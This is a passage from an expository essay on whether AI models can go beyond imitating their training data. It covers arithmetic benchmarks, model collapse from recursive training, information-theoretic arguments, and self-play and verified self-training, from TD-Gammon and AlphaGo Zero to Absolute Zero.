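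These results undermine the suggestion that language models inherently cannot do long calculations. They are weaker evidence against the claim about imitation, because reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers. Small networks that learn multiplication from examples provide better evidence. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compared an ordinary model that failed on four-digit multiplication with one that learned it perfectly. The successful model had trained on examples with written working, which the researchers gradually removed, and it had learned to store partial results and retrieve them later. According to UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a two-layer network that had failed completely reached 99 per cent accuracy once training also required it to keep track of running sums.

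Changing how a model represents numbers can help as well. Ordinary models split a long number into several tokens. Kreitner and colleagues instead gave each number a single token that contained its binary digits. Small models then learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly from 30 million examples per task, a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of 15-digit numbers, so they cannot have memorized the answers. However, the test problems came from the same range as the training problems, while the failures Dziri and colleagues found were on problems outside the range their models were trained on.

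Some signs of rote learning fade as models grow. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) examined multiplication errors in Qwen models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. In the larger models, wrong answers were more often off by 10, 20 or another multiple of ten up to 100, which is what happens when someone doing long multiplication slips in one column. Yet GPT-5.2 can multiply nine-digit numbers and still sometimes fails on very small problems, so it does not have a method in the sense that a calculator does.

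Models have improved less at logic puzzles than at multiplication. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 300 puzzles and found that it solved 81 times as many at its highest reasoning setting as with no reasoning. But as of early 2026, the best models tested solved only 27 per cent when they had to answer directly. At the highest setting, 35 per cent of requests to GPT-5.2 failed before it returned an answer.

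### Changing the question

Another way to detect rote learning is to change a familiar problem so that the method still works but the remembered answer is wrong. In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 36 is 81. In base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, the same sum is 82. A system that has only memorized sums will answer 81.

Bender and colleagues relied on studies in which researchers had altered tests of language understanding to remove accidental cues, and found that models had been using those cues to get high scores. This was a fair criticism of the models of the time, such as Google's BERT, and a good reason to distrust a high score on any fixed test.

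*BeyondBench* (2025) generates new problems for each evaluation. Letting GPT-5 search the web improved its results on ordinary benchmarks by 16 to 17 per cent, because the questions and answers are online, but by only 1.5 per cent on the new problems. On the benchmark's hard logic grids, the kind of puzzle that Dziri and colleagues used, GPT-5 reached 58.4 per cent when it could run code. It had not seen those answers before, so it must have worked most of them out, though it may well have seen the general method. It failed on the other 41.6 per cent, which suggests that even if it knew the method, it could not carry it out reliably.

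### How much a model can memorize

Models memorize some text. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* notes that this happens particularly with passages repeated in their training data. Bender and colleagues described a method for extracting personal information from a model's training data, and it worked better on larger models.

By a rough calculation, a model can store only a small part of its training text word for word. The largest Qwen3 model that Kreitner and colleagues tested has 235 billion parameters, which take up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which take up roughly 144 terabytes at about four bytes each, or about 300 times as much space as the parameters. Chiang mentions a program that compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 115 megabytes without losing anything. At that rate, the training text would still take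 up about 17 terabytes, so the model could store about 3 per cent of it if its parameters held nothing else.

A model can recite a famous speech but not an obscure blog post because text that appears many times needs to be stored only once. For everything else, it has to rely on patterns that many texts share. Chiang would agree, since lossy compression loses the exact words. The disagreement is about whether those patterns can include anything the writers did not know.

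### Predicting what the writer could not predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who research the risks of advanced AI, argue on the website If Anyone Builds It that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A doctor writing a report copies the patient's ammonia level from the laboratory result, but a model predicting the next words of that report has to estimate the level from the patient's symptoms. The model often can't know the answer, but its probabilities improve as it learns more medicine.

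*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, extends the argument to Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets but never found the laws behind them. His record still contains evidence of those laws. If a model had to predict each position of Mars before Brahe wrote it down, training would reward anything inside the model that helped it work out how planets move, whether or not Brahe understood this himself.

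This is a good reply to the idea that a model trained on human text can learn only what the writers knew. In a small real example, a model also learned more than its training task explicitly required. The New Atlantis describes how Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, trained a model in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The model learned to distinguish happy reviewers from angry ones without being told which reviews were positive, because a reviewer's mood helps to predict the next character. The reviewers knew their own moods, however, so this is a much weaker result than discovering a law of planetary motion would be.

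A model may not make a discovery even if training would reward it. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that a model trained by imitation can surpass people in principle, and they mention studies in which models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Such a model can still predict orbits well. Astronomers before Kepler predicted the planets' positions fairly accurately by adding circles to circles, and a model could do something similar with Brahe's records. The distinction that Chomsky and colleagues draw between prediction and explanation matters in practice here, because circles fitted to the path of Mars don't help predict the path of a new comet, while Newton's law of gravity applies to both.

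## What happens when a model trains on its own output without a check

Brahe's records contain evidence about the planets that he never noticed, so a model trained on them has something to discover. It is harder to see what a model could discover in text it wrote itself. If a second model trains on the first one's output, a third trains on the second's, and nobody checks any of it, the repetition argument implies that the later models will at best match the first. Research on model collapse shows that they can get steadily worse.

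### Refitting a bell curve

Collapse can happen without language or neural networks, even in a model as simple as a bell curve. The mean (the position of the curve's centre) and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) completely define the curve. In each round, we draw n random numbers from the current curve, calculate their mean and variance, and use those values to define a new curve. We then discard the numbers and repeat the process with the new curve.

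Each new curve is on average slightly narrower than the last. A set of numbers lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the variance measured around its own mean comes out too low. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the size of this familiar bias:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With 100 numbers per round, the curve loses 1 per cent of its variance each time. After 100 rounds it has about 37 per cent of the original variance left (0.99¹⁰⁰), and after 500 rounds less than 1 per cent. The error in each round is small, but the errors tend to go in the same direction, so they add up.

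Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they calculate the variance. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the actual variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1.

These two facts are compatible because an average can hide what happens in most runs. Suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average factor is 1, but a run that gets one of each ends up with 0.75 of its original variance. Over many rounds the variance shrinks towards zero in nearly every run, but grows enough in a few to keep the average level. For the corrected bell curve with 100 numbers per round, the median run has about 36 per cent of its variance left after 100 rounds. Developers train only a few series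 of models, so *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) warns against relying on average error alone. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that a mixture of two bell curves also loses all its spread.

Words can disappear in a similar way. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of a text, and each generation writes 1,000 words by picking them at random from the previous generation's text. There is a 37 per cent chance that the next text doesn't contain the word, and then no later generation can learn it. A real language model never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so a word missing from one text can still appear in a later one. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output has little variety left and hardly resembles the original data.

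### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that collection and had it write another, and so on for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

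Each generation's perplexity was measured on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations received none of the original text, but performance fell only slightly when each generation also received a random 10 per cent of that text.

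The later generations wrote more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, as the theory predicts. They also wrote some text that the original model would never have produced, because each generation learned its predecessors' mistakes.

The models got worse, but they were far from useless. Even after a rise of 28 points, perplexity was about 62, far better than the 115 the model scored before it trained on Wikipedia. Shumailov and colleagues also generated the text with beam search, which probably made the decline worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling one at random, so it leaves out much of the unlikely text from the start.

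### Keeping the old data

In the bell-curve example and the harsher version of the Wikipedia experiment, each generation's output replaces the data before it. In practice, the rest of the internet remains when a new model comes out. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues tested an earlier claim that replacing the old data causes collapse, and that models avoid collapse if developers add the new synthetic data to the old.

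The bell curve shows why this helps. If all the numbers stay in one pool, the newest batch makes up half of the pool in the second round, a third in the third, and a hundredth in the hundredth, so its errors matter less and less. In round t the curve loses only 1/(n × t²) of its expected variance. With 100 numbers per round, it loses 1 per cent in the first round, 0.25 per cent in the second and 0.11 per cent in the third. Kazdan and colleagues give the limit:

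expected final variance = original variance × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For n = 100 this is 98.4 per cent of the original variance, however many rounds follow. The mean also stays close to its original value, with a typical error that never exceeds about an eighth of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance). If each batch replaces the last, the mean's typical error reaches a full standard deviation after 100 rounds, even with the corrected variance.

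Language models behaved the same way. Kazdan and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instructions and responses. Error on real examples kept rising when each generation trained only on the previous one's output. It stayed stable when each generation trained on the real examples and all the synthetic ones so far, even though the real examples made up a smaller share of the data each time.

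Keeping everything makes each generation more expensive to train than the last. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise, in which all the data stay in the pool but each model trains on a random selection of fixed size. The error grew more than it did with the whole pool, but less than it did with replacement, and it usually levelled off. They found this in five kinds of task, including training language models from scratch on simple children's stories. (The "real" stories in that test were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

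They also found that adding a small amount of synthetic data reduced the error on real data when real data were scarce, but adding any amount increased it when real data were plentiful.

### What counts as collapse

Some researchers still describe the danger in stronger terms. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent can stop a model from improving.

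Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "collapse". Kazdan and colleagues use the word for a decline that continues until a model is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it whenever a model's error is significantly larger than if the model had been trained on the same amount of natural data. A model can easily meet the second definition without coming close to the first.

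The bell curve with a growing pool does this. After 100 rounds the pool contains 10,000 numbers, of which only the first 100 are real. The expected squared error of the mean is about 1.6 per cent of the original variance, roughly 160 times the 0.01 per cent it would be with 10,000 real numbers. The curve has collapsed by the second definition, but not by Kazdan and colleagues' definition, because its centre and width are still almost the same as the original's.

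For the repetition argument to hold, models only have to fail to improve, not become useless, and the bell curve example supports this. The first 100 real numbers gave an expected squared error of 1 per cent, and adding 9,900 synthetic numbers raised it slightly. Keeping the old data stopped the error from growing much, but the synthetic numbers added no information about the original curve.

### The data-processing inequality

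A general theorem explains why the synthetic numbers did not help. It uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The data-processing inequality applies when someone produces Z from Y alone, perhaps with the help of random numbers that have nothing to do with X:

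I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Suppose a nurse measures a patient's temperature as 38.4 degrees and writes down 38. A clerk who sees only the note can copy it, translate it or write about it at length, but cannot recover the missing decimal.

To apply the theorem to self-training, let X be some fact about the world, Y the text a model trained on, and Z the text it writes. The model's text then cannot contain more information about the world than its training text. A second model trained only on the first model's text has no other source of information, so according to the argument, self-training adds nothing.

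The theorem is true, and it shows that training on its own output cannot teach a model facts that it has no way to work out. For example, if nothing in a model's training text bears on yesterday's rainfall in Lima, the model cannot learn the amount by writing about Lima.

But it doesn't follow that self-training adds nothing, because mutual information doesn't measure what is gained by working something out. Two numbers determine their product, so a person who multiplies them gains zero bits by this measure. In the same sense, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem adds no information to the axioms it starts from. Turing's first reply to Lovelace made a similar point about facts and their consequences.

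*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) illustrates the difference with a search for a ball hidden in one of 1,024 boxes. The full row of boxes contains 10 bits of information about where the ball is. Someone who has time to open only half of the boxes gains 5.5 bits on average. With more time, the searcher can gain the remaining 4.5, although nobody has added anything to the boxes. The theorem limits how much information there is to find, but it doesn't determine how much a particular searcher will find.

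### Why pure imitation stands still

Zenil and colleagues have a better argument against self-training, and it concerns what the training rewards. Suppose a model with probabilities Q writes an unlimited amount of text, and a successor with probabilities R trains to predict it. The successor's average penalty is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures how unpredictable the text is, and the successor can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q and is zero only if they are the same, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

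In a simplified version of the medical report, the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70 per cent and "normal" 30 per cent. The successor's average penalty on the model's text is 0.611 if it also gives "elevated" 70 per cent, 0.632 if it gives 60 per cent, and 0.639 if it gives 80 per cent. If the true figure in hospitals is 80 per cent, the training penalizes the successor for moving towards the truth, just as it would for any other departure from the model's probabilities.

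In practice the amount of text is limited, so the successor will differ slightly from the model by chance, and nothing makes these differences more likely to be improvements. Zenil and colleagues also calculate how chance reduces variety when each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N items. If variety means the probability that two randomly chosen items differ, each round removes 1/N of it on average, which matches the bell curve's loss of variance.

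The argument changes once some outside correction enters the process. In Zenil and colleagues' simplest model, each generation is a mixture of the true probabilities P and the previous generation's probabilities:

new Q = α × P + (1 − α) × old Q

Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α, so the share of the original error that remains is the product of these factors over all the rounds. The rounds can remove the error completely even if α does not stay above some minimum.

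Number the rounds from t = 0 and let α be 1/(t + 2), so that the outside share is a half in the first round, then a third, then a quarter. The remaining error is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 1/(t + 1) of the error after t rounds. After 99 rounds, 1 per cent of the error remains, and it keeps shrinking towards zero even though the outside share does too.

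Now let α be 1/(t + 2)², which starts at a quarter and falls to a ninth and then a sixteenth. The remaining error is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …

This product approaches one half. After 99 rounds, 50.5 per cent of the original error remains, and further rounds can never reduce it below half. The two schedules give different results because the shares in the first add up to infinity if the process continues forever, while those in the second add up to only about 0.64.

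These calculations leave out the random errors from limited samples. Zenil and colleagues show that both kinds of error disappear if the sample size also grows fast enough. With the first schedule, (t + 2)² samples in round t are enough.

Turgeman and Tirer studied a case closer to training on the web, where new human and machine writing arrive together, unlabelled. They modelled the data with bell curves and kept all the earlier data. The fitted curve converges on the true one if a fixed share of each new batch is real, however small that share is. The share can even shrink towards zero, but it has to shrink more slowly than in Zenil and colleagues' model, because each new batch is also a smaller part of the growing pool. With batches of equal size, a real share of 1/t in batch t is too small.

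A model may also converge too slowly to be useful. When at least half of each batch is real data, doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the squared error of the mean. When only a tenth is real, the number of rounds must increase about 32-fold to halve the error. Turgeman and Tirer therefore still see good reason to detect and remove generated text.

### A loop with and without outside evidence

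Zenil and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of zeros and ones. A program received the first eight digits and then had 14 rounds to work out the rule. In the closed version, it predicted another digit in each round and added its own prediction to the evidence. In a second version, it instead received the true value of a randomly chosen digit, and in a third, the true value of the digit it was least sure about.

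The closed version finished with 53.8 per cent accuracy on later digits, little better than guessing, and found one of the 48 rules. The program reached 99 per cent accuracy and found 42 rules when given random true digits, and it found all 48 when given the digits it predicted with the least confidence. In every version, the program's current theory fitted all the evidence it had accepted. This was no sign of success in the closed version, because its predictions always agreed with the theory that had produced them.

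The result illustrates the argument well, but it was almost inevitable, because a program that uses its own predictions as evidence can never get evidence against the theory it is using. The open versions also received correct answers, which help much more than a checker that only accepts or rejects proposals.

According to the paper's subtitle, self-improvement and the technological singularity "are not near" without "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit models, such as programs, equations or proofs, and testing them. The argument is more modest, since Zenil and colleagues give no date or probability for advanced AI and do not claim that every system that trains on its own output collapses. They accept that a system can write nearly all of its own training data and still improve if a proof checker, the rules of a game or a measured running time determines what counts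 as success. They also accept that an AI system could run experiments without people and learn from the results.

They also apply this to current systems. They think frontier developers already combine language models with symbolic methods, and they cite Fable and Astra, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They no longer regard these as purely statistical language models and consider them better, though still limited, candidates for the kind of discovery they have in mind. An ordinary neural network would also qualify if it learned to build and test explicit models. Their argument therefore counts against a model that only imitates itself, but it doesn't settle how far today's leading systems can go.

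### What computation can add

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues address the weakness in the argument from the data-processing inequality. They propose a measure of how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

The measure is based on compression. Suppose someone wants to send a dataset in as few bits as possible. The sender can write a program that captures the data's patterns, and then send whatever the program fails to predict. A longer program may capture more patterns and leave less to send afterwards. Finzi and colleagues consider only programs P that run within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes the total:

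|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the expected number of bits needed for everything else about the data X. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best program. The second term, for that same program, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks random to an observer with that much computing time. A sequence that just repeats 01 has little of either. A record of coin tosses has a lot of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because it contains no patterns to learn.

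Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with rows of 64 cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. A simple rule updates all the cells at once, giving each a new value that depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. They started from random rows, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They compared three rules, known by their standard numbers:

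- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 updates the row has merely shifted sideways. The models learned this quickly and then had nothing left to learn.
- Under rule 30, the last row looked random to the models, and they made no progress.
- Under rule 54, the rows contained complicated but partly predictable structures, and the models kept improving as they received more computing power.

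Each of these rules takes only eight bits to write down, and the computer applied each one the same number of times, but only rule 54 produced data with high epiplexity. Computation can therefore create structure for a model to learn, but it can also create noise or trivial output.

This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because mutual information doesn't depend on computing time. An observer with unlimited computing power could apply rule 54 to the first row, so it would learn nothing from seeing the last one, but an observer that can't do this calculation in the time available can learn a lot from seeing the result. The information about the outside world stays the same while the amount of learnable structure grows. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero acquired megabytes of knowledge about a game whose rules are short.

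Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn in data, and Finzi and colleagues point out that a high value doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. It also gives little reason to expect a language model to improve by only imitating its own output. The model's ordinary output has plenty of structure, but the model already predicts that output as well as any program could.

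Self-generated text is more promising as training data when the model uses more computation to produce it than it normally uses to predict it. GPT-5, for example, multiplied long numbers far more accurately with long reasoning than with minimal reasoning. Such a model could train its quick answers on its slow ones and might improve without any new information about the world, though it would also learn any mistakes in the slow answers.

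### Gains from unfiltered text

In 2026, two groups found that models can improve by training on their own output even when nobody checks it. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave models about 10,000 programming problems and collected one answer to each. They removed empty answers and one-line fragments but never ran the programs or checked whether they were correct. Then they trained each model on its own answers.

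All six models tested improved on a separate set of competition problems. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters solved 55.3 per cent at the first attempt, up from 42.4 per cent. On the hard problems, its chance of finding a solution in five attempts rose from 31.1 to 54.1 per cent, so the training had not simply narrowed its output to one approach. Adjusting the temperature of the original model raised its first-attempt score to only 43.5 per cent.

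Zhang, Bai and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some positions, only one token is correct. At others, such as the start of a function, several tokens are reasonable and lead to different solutions. A low temperature prevents mistakes at the first kind of position but reduces variety at the second, while a high temperature preserves variety but allows more mistakes. The researchers collected the training answers using settings that discarded unlikely tokens. The retrained model gave less probability to wrong tokens where only one was correct, but still spread probability across several tokens where more than one was reasonable.

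So these models imitated a version of themselves from which the researchers had removed the unlikely tokens, which are often mistakes. The chess models that outplayed their teachers benefited from a similar removal of mistakes. Zenil and colleagues' result about exact copies doesn't apply here, because a person had changed what the successor was copying.

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, removed the problems as well. They gave small base models only the marker that opens a text, let them write whatever came next, and trained them on about five million tokens of the result. Sina Alemohammad was also the lead author of one of the earlier papers that warned about collapse.

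A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters improved at reasoning, mathematics and programming. Training on the same amount of ordinary public text did not improve its mathematics and made its programming worse. But some of the gains were temporary. On school-level word problems, training on text sampled at a temperature of 1.25 produced a sharp early improvement, which faded as that training continued.

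Training also produced gains, though smaller ones, at a temperature of 1, where the model samples from its own probabilities without changing them. The argument about exact copies gives no reason to expect these gains, but it assumes unlimited text. With five million tokens, a model can still move away from its starting point, and here the change improved it for a while.

The same procedure did not improve a small Llama model at mathematics and made it considerably worse at programming. The Qwen2.5 model improved most when trained on its own text, less on text from a larger Qwen2.5 model, and less still on text from a more capable Qwen3 model. Text from Llama often made it worse. If the model had been picking up new knowledge, the more capable model's text should have helped it more than its own. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the training brings out abilities a model already has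 but does not fully use, and does not reliably create missing ones.

That conclusion is compatible with the repetition argument, but another of their experiments makes it harder to describe those abilities as stored text. They trained a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on its own output, then gave it the openings of 30,000 passages from its original training text. Before the self-training, it completed about 540 of them word for word, and afterwards it completed about 34. Over the same training, its score on a test of science questions rose by about 2.5 percentage points.

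## What happens when a model trains on its own output after a check

Training a model on everything it writes only rewards it for copying itself. The model can improve if a verifier first removes the wrong answers. It writes many answers to each problem and trains on the ones that pass the check, and then the improved model repeats the process.

For a problem x, let Q(y | x) be the probability that the model writes the answer y, and let p(x) be the combined probability of all the answers that pass. The model then trains on answers with these probabilities:

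new Q(y | x) = Q(y | x) / p(x) if y passes, and 0 if y fails

The outputs that pass the check follow the model's old distribution, restricted to correct answers and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, each correct solution is 50 times as common in the training data as it was in the model's output. The best possible successor still copies its training data exactly, but the data no longer contain the model's mistakes.

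Suppose developers write 1,000 new problems and a model tries each one 100 times, with a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt. Its 100,000 attempts produce about 2,000 correct solutions that were in no dataset. The model solves about 867 of the problems at least once and has no correct solutions to learn from for the other 133. If training on the solutions to the 867 raises its success rate on the remaining problems to 4 per cent, another 100 attempts at each should solve all but about two.

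The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the new training data depend on the verifier's verdicts as well as on the model. When an attempt has a 2 per cent chance of passing, the verdict carries 0.14 bits on average, so 100,000 verdicts carry at most about 14,000 bits. This is information about the world if the verifier is a laboratory test. A proof checker contributes computation instead, because its verdicts already follow from the axioms.

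### Backgammon from random moves

The result of a game is unusually easy to check, because the rules decide who has won. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that used this check. Its neural network estimated each side's chances from the board position. In training, the network chose the moves for both sides, always taking the one with the best estimate. It began with random weights, so it played the first games badly, and they could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60.

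After each move, training changed every weight w by a small amount:

change in w = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σₖ λ^(t−k) × ∂Yₖ/∂w

Yₜ is the network's estimate after t moves, α is a small constant, and ∂Yₖ/∂w measures how strongly the weight affects the estimate for position k. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 60 to 70 per cent in one move, the earlier figure was probably too low, so training raises it. λ controls how much of the correction reaches older positions. With λ at 0.7, a position three moves further back receives about a third of it. Samuel's checkers program corrected its scores in a similar way. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Without that result, training would only make the network's estimates agree with one another.

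The best network given only the raw board played 200,000 games against itself. It became about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. Self-play from a random start had therefore worked as well as training on expert games. To get beyond that level, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the network's input, so the versions that played against masters contained some human knowledge of the game.

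In 1991 the program lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. The next version, with more training and some ability to look ahead, lost 7 points over 38 games. A later version lost 1 point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, where the opponent had a good chance of hitting it. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out the alternatives thousands of times with different dice, and moving one of the back checkers came out ahead. Experts had not put this idea into the program, since they believed the opposite. A few top players tried the new move and won tournaments, and by 1995 the old one had almost vanished from competition.

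The dice also helped the training by continually producing unfamiliar positions and ensuring that even random play eventually ended. In a game without dice, a program that plays only itself can settle into a narrow set of positions and learn a terrible strategy that happens to work when it plays itself. Tesauro notes that this had happened in checkers and Go.

### Move 37

Early self-play programs for Go reached only a weak amateur level, so DeepMind's AlphaGo started by imitating human experts. One of its networks learned to predict their moves and then improved through reinforcement learning (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). A second network learned from self-play games to predict the winner. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

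Several of AlphaGo's moves in the second game surprised the expert commentators, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). The most famous is move 37. The AlphaGo team put the chance of a person playing it at 1 in 10,000, in a statement reproduced by the website History of Information. A program that only imitated people and sampled at a low temperature would almost never have chosen it. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey argues that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value in self-play, and that another training run might never have tried such moves.

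Most moves that people almost never play are bad, so a move's rarity doesn't show that it is good. People can also find good rare moves. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which the AlphaGo team gave the same odds as move 37. Move 37 matters for the repetition argument because AlphaGo had a reason to prefer it that did not come from how often people play it.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo trained partly on human games, so it was unclear how much of its skill came from them. Silver and colleagues removed those games in AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

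AlphaGo Zero has one neural network with two outputs. Given the current position and the moves leading up to it, the network assigns a probability P to each possible move, and estimates who will win. The program does not simply play the most probable move. It first runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. At each step, a simulation takes the move with the highest value of

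Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability or which the search has rarely visited. Suppose the search has made 100 visits, 80 of them to a move with P = 0.6. With c at 1, that move's bonus is 0.6 × 10 / 81, or 0.07. A move with P = 0.01 and no visits has a bonus of 0.01 × 10 / 1, or 0.10. So the search eventually tries moves to which the network gives a very low probability, and if one of them leads to good positions, its Q rises and the search returns to it.

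After the simulations, the program chooses a move according to how often the search visited each option. If the network gave three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the search visited them 200, 1,200 and 200 times, the search probabilities, written π, are 12.5, 75 and 12.5 per cent. These are usually much better than the network's initial probabilities because the search takes account of the moves that could follow.

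Those improved probabilities become the network's training target, along with the result of the game, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If v is the network's estimate of the result, training minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ π × log P

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term is the same kind of penalty that a language model receives for failing to predict the next token. AlphaGo Zero is therefore an imitator as well, but it imitates the moves that it chooses after 1,600 simulations, and a better network makes the next search better. A model that trains its quick answers on its slow ones follows the same principle, except that here the rules of Go also settle who won.

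Two further safeguards kept the loop from going wrong. The program added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, which varied the play as dice do in backgammon. A newly trained network replaced the best network so far in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against it.

The first version trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that program by 100 games to 0. A larger version played 29 million games against itself over 40 days. It then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but had started from human games and hand-made features, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

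Silver and colleagues also measured how much the search added. On a rating scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games, the larger version scored 5,185 with the search and 3,055 when its network played its most probable move without looking ahead.

To compare self-play with imitation, DeepMind trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves. This network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training, even though AlphaGo Zero's network was worse at predicting professionals' moves.

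People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules and a scoring system, the knowledge that the board is a grid that looks the same when rotated or reflected, a network design borrowed from image recognition, and the search method, but no advice on strategy. During training it found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It was also slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners pick up almost at once.

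*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied a more general version of the method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

Go professionals appear to have learned from these programs, as backgammon players had from TD-Gammon. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Scientific American reports that the quality of their decisions stayed about the same for 66 years, then began to improve after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017. Players also began to play new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, professionals' new moves had on average been worse than familiar ones.

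The timing does not prove that AI caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues say only that it "may have" done so. They used a Go program to judge the moves, which could favour players who had adopted the style of such programs.

### Language models and human problems

Researchers applied the same loop to language models, using problems instead of games, in well-known papers such as STaR (2022) and *Beyond Human Data* (2023). *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as having the model solve problems, keep the solutions whose final answers match a reference, and train on those. The model generates the reasoning, so people supply only the problems and answers. This saves a lot of work, since marking the individual steps of solutions for one mathematics collection took about 800,000 human labels.

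A check on the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. GPT-3 often got the right answer to a multiplication problem despite mistakes in its working, and such a check would have kept those answers.

DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a prominent example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, learns from failures as well as successes, because training makes unrewarded attempts less likely. The rewards still require correct answers to compare the attempts with. In all of these systems, people also choose the problems the model practises on, and they have to write new ones once it has mastered those.

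### Models that set their own problems

Absolute Zero (2025) has a model write the problems too. One copy proposes small programming tasks, and another tries to solve them. Given a program that doubles a number and adds 3, the solver might have to predict its output for the input 5, find an input that gives 13, or write the program from a few inputs and outputs. An interpreter runs the code to check each answer, so nobody has to supply the correct one.

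A model can set some problems that it can't already solve, because many problems are easier to make than to solve. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that this difference allows a model to teach itself. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors of the product. Whoever sets this problem knows the answer without being able to factor large numbers.

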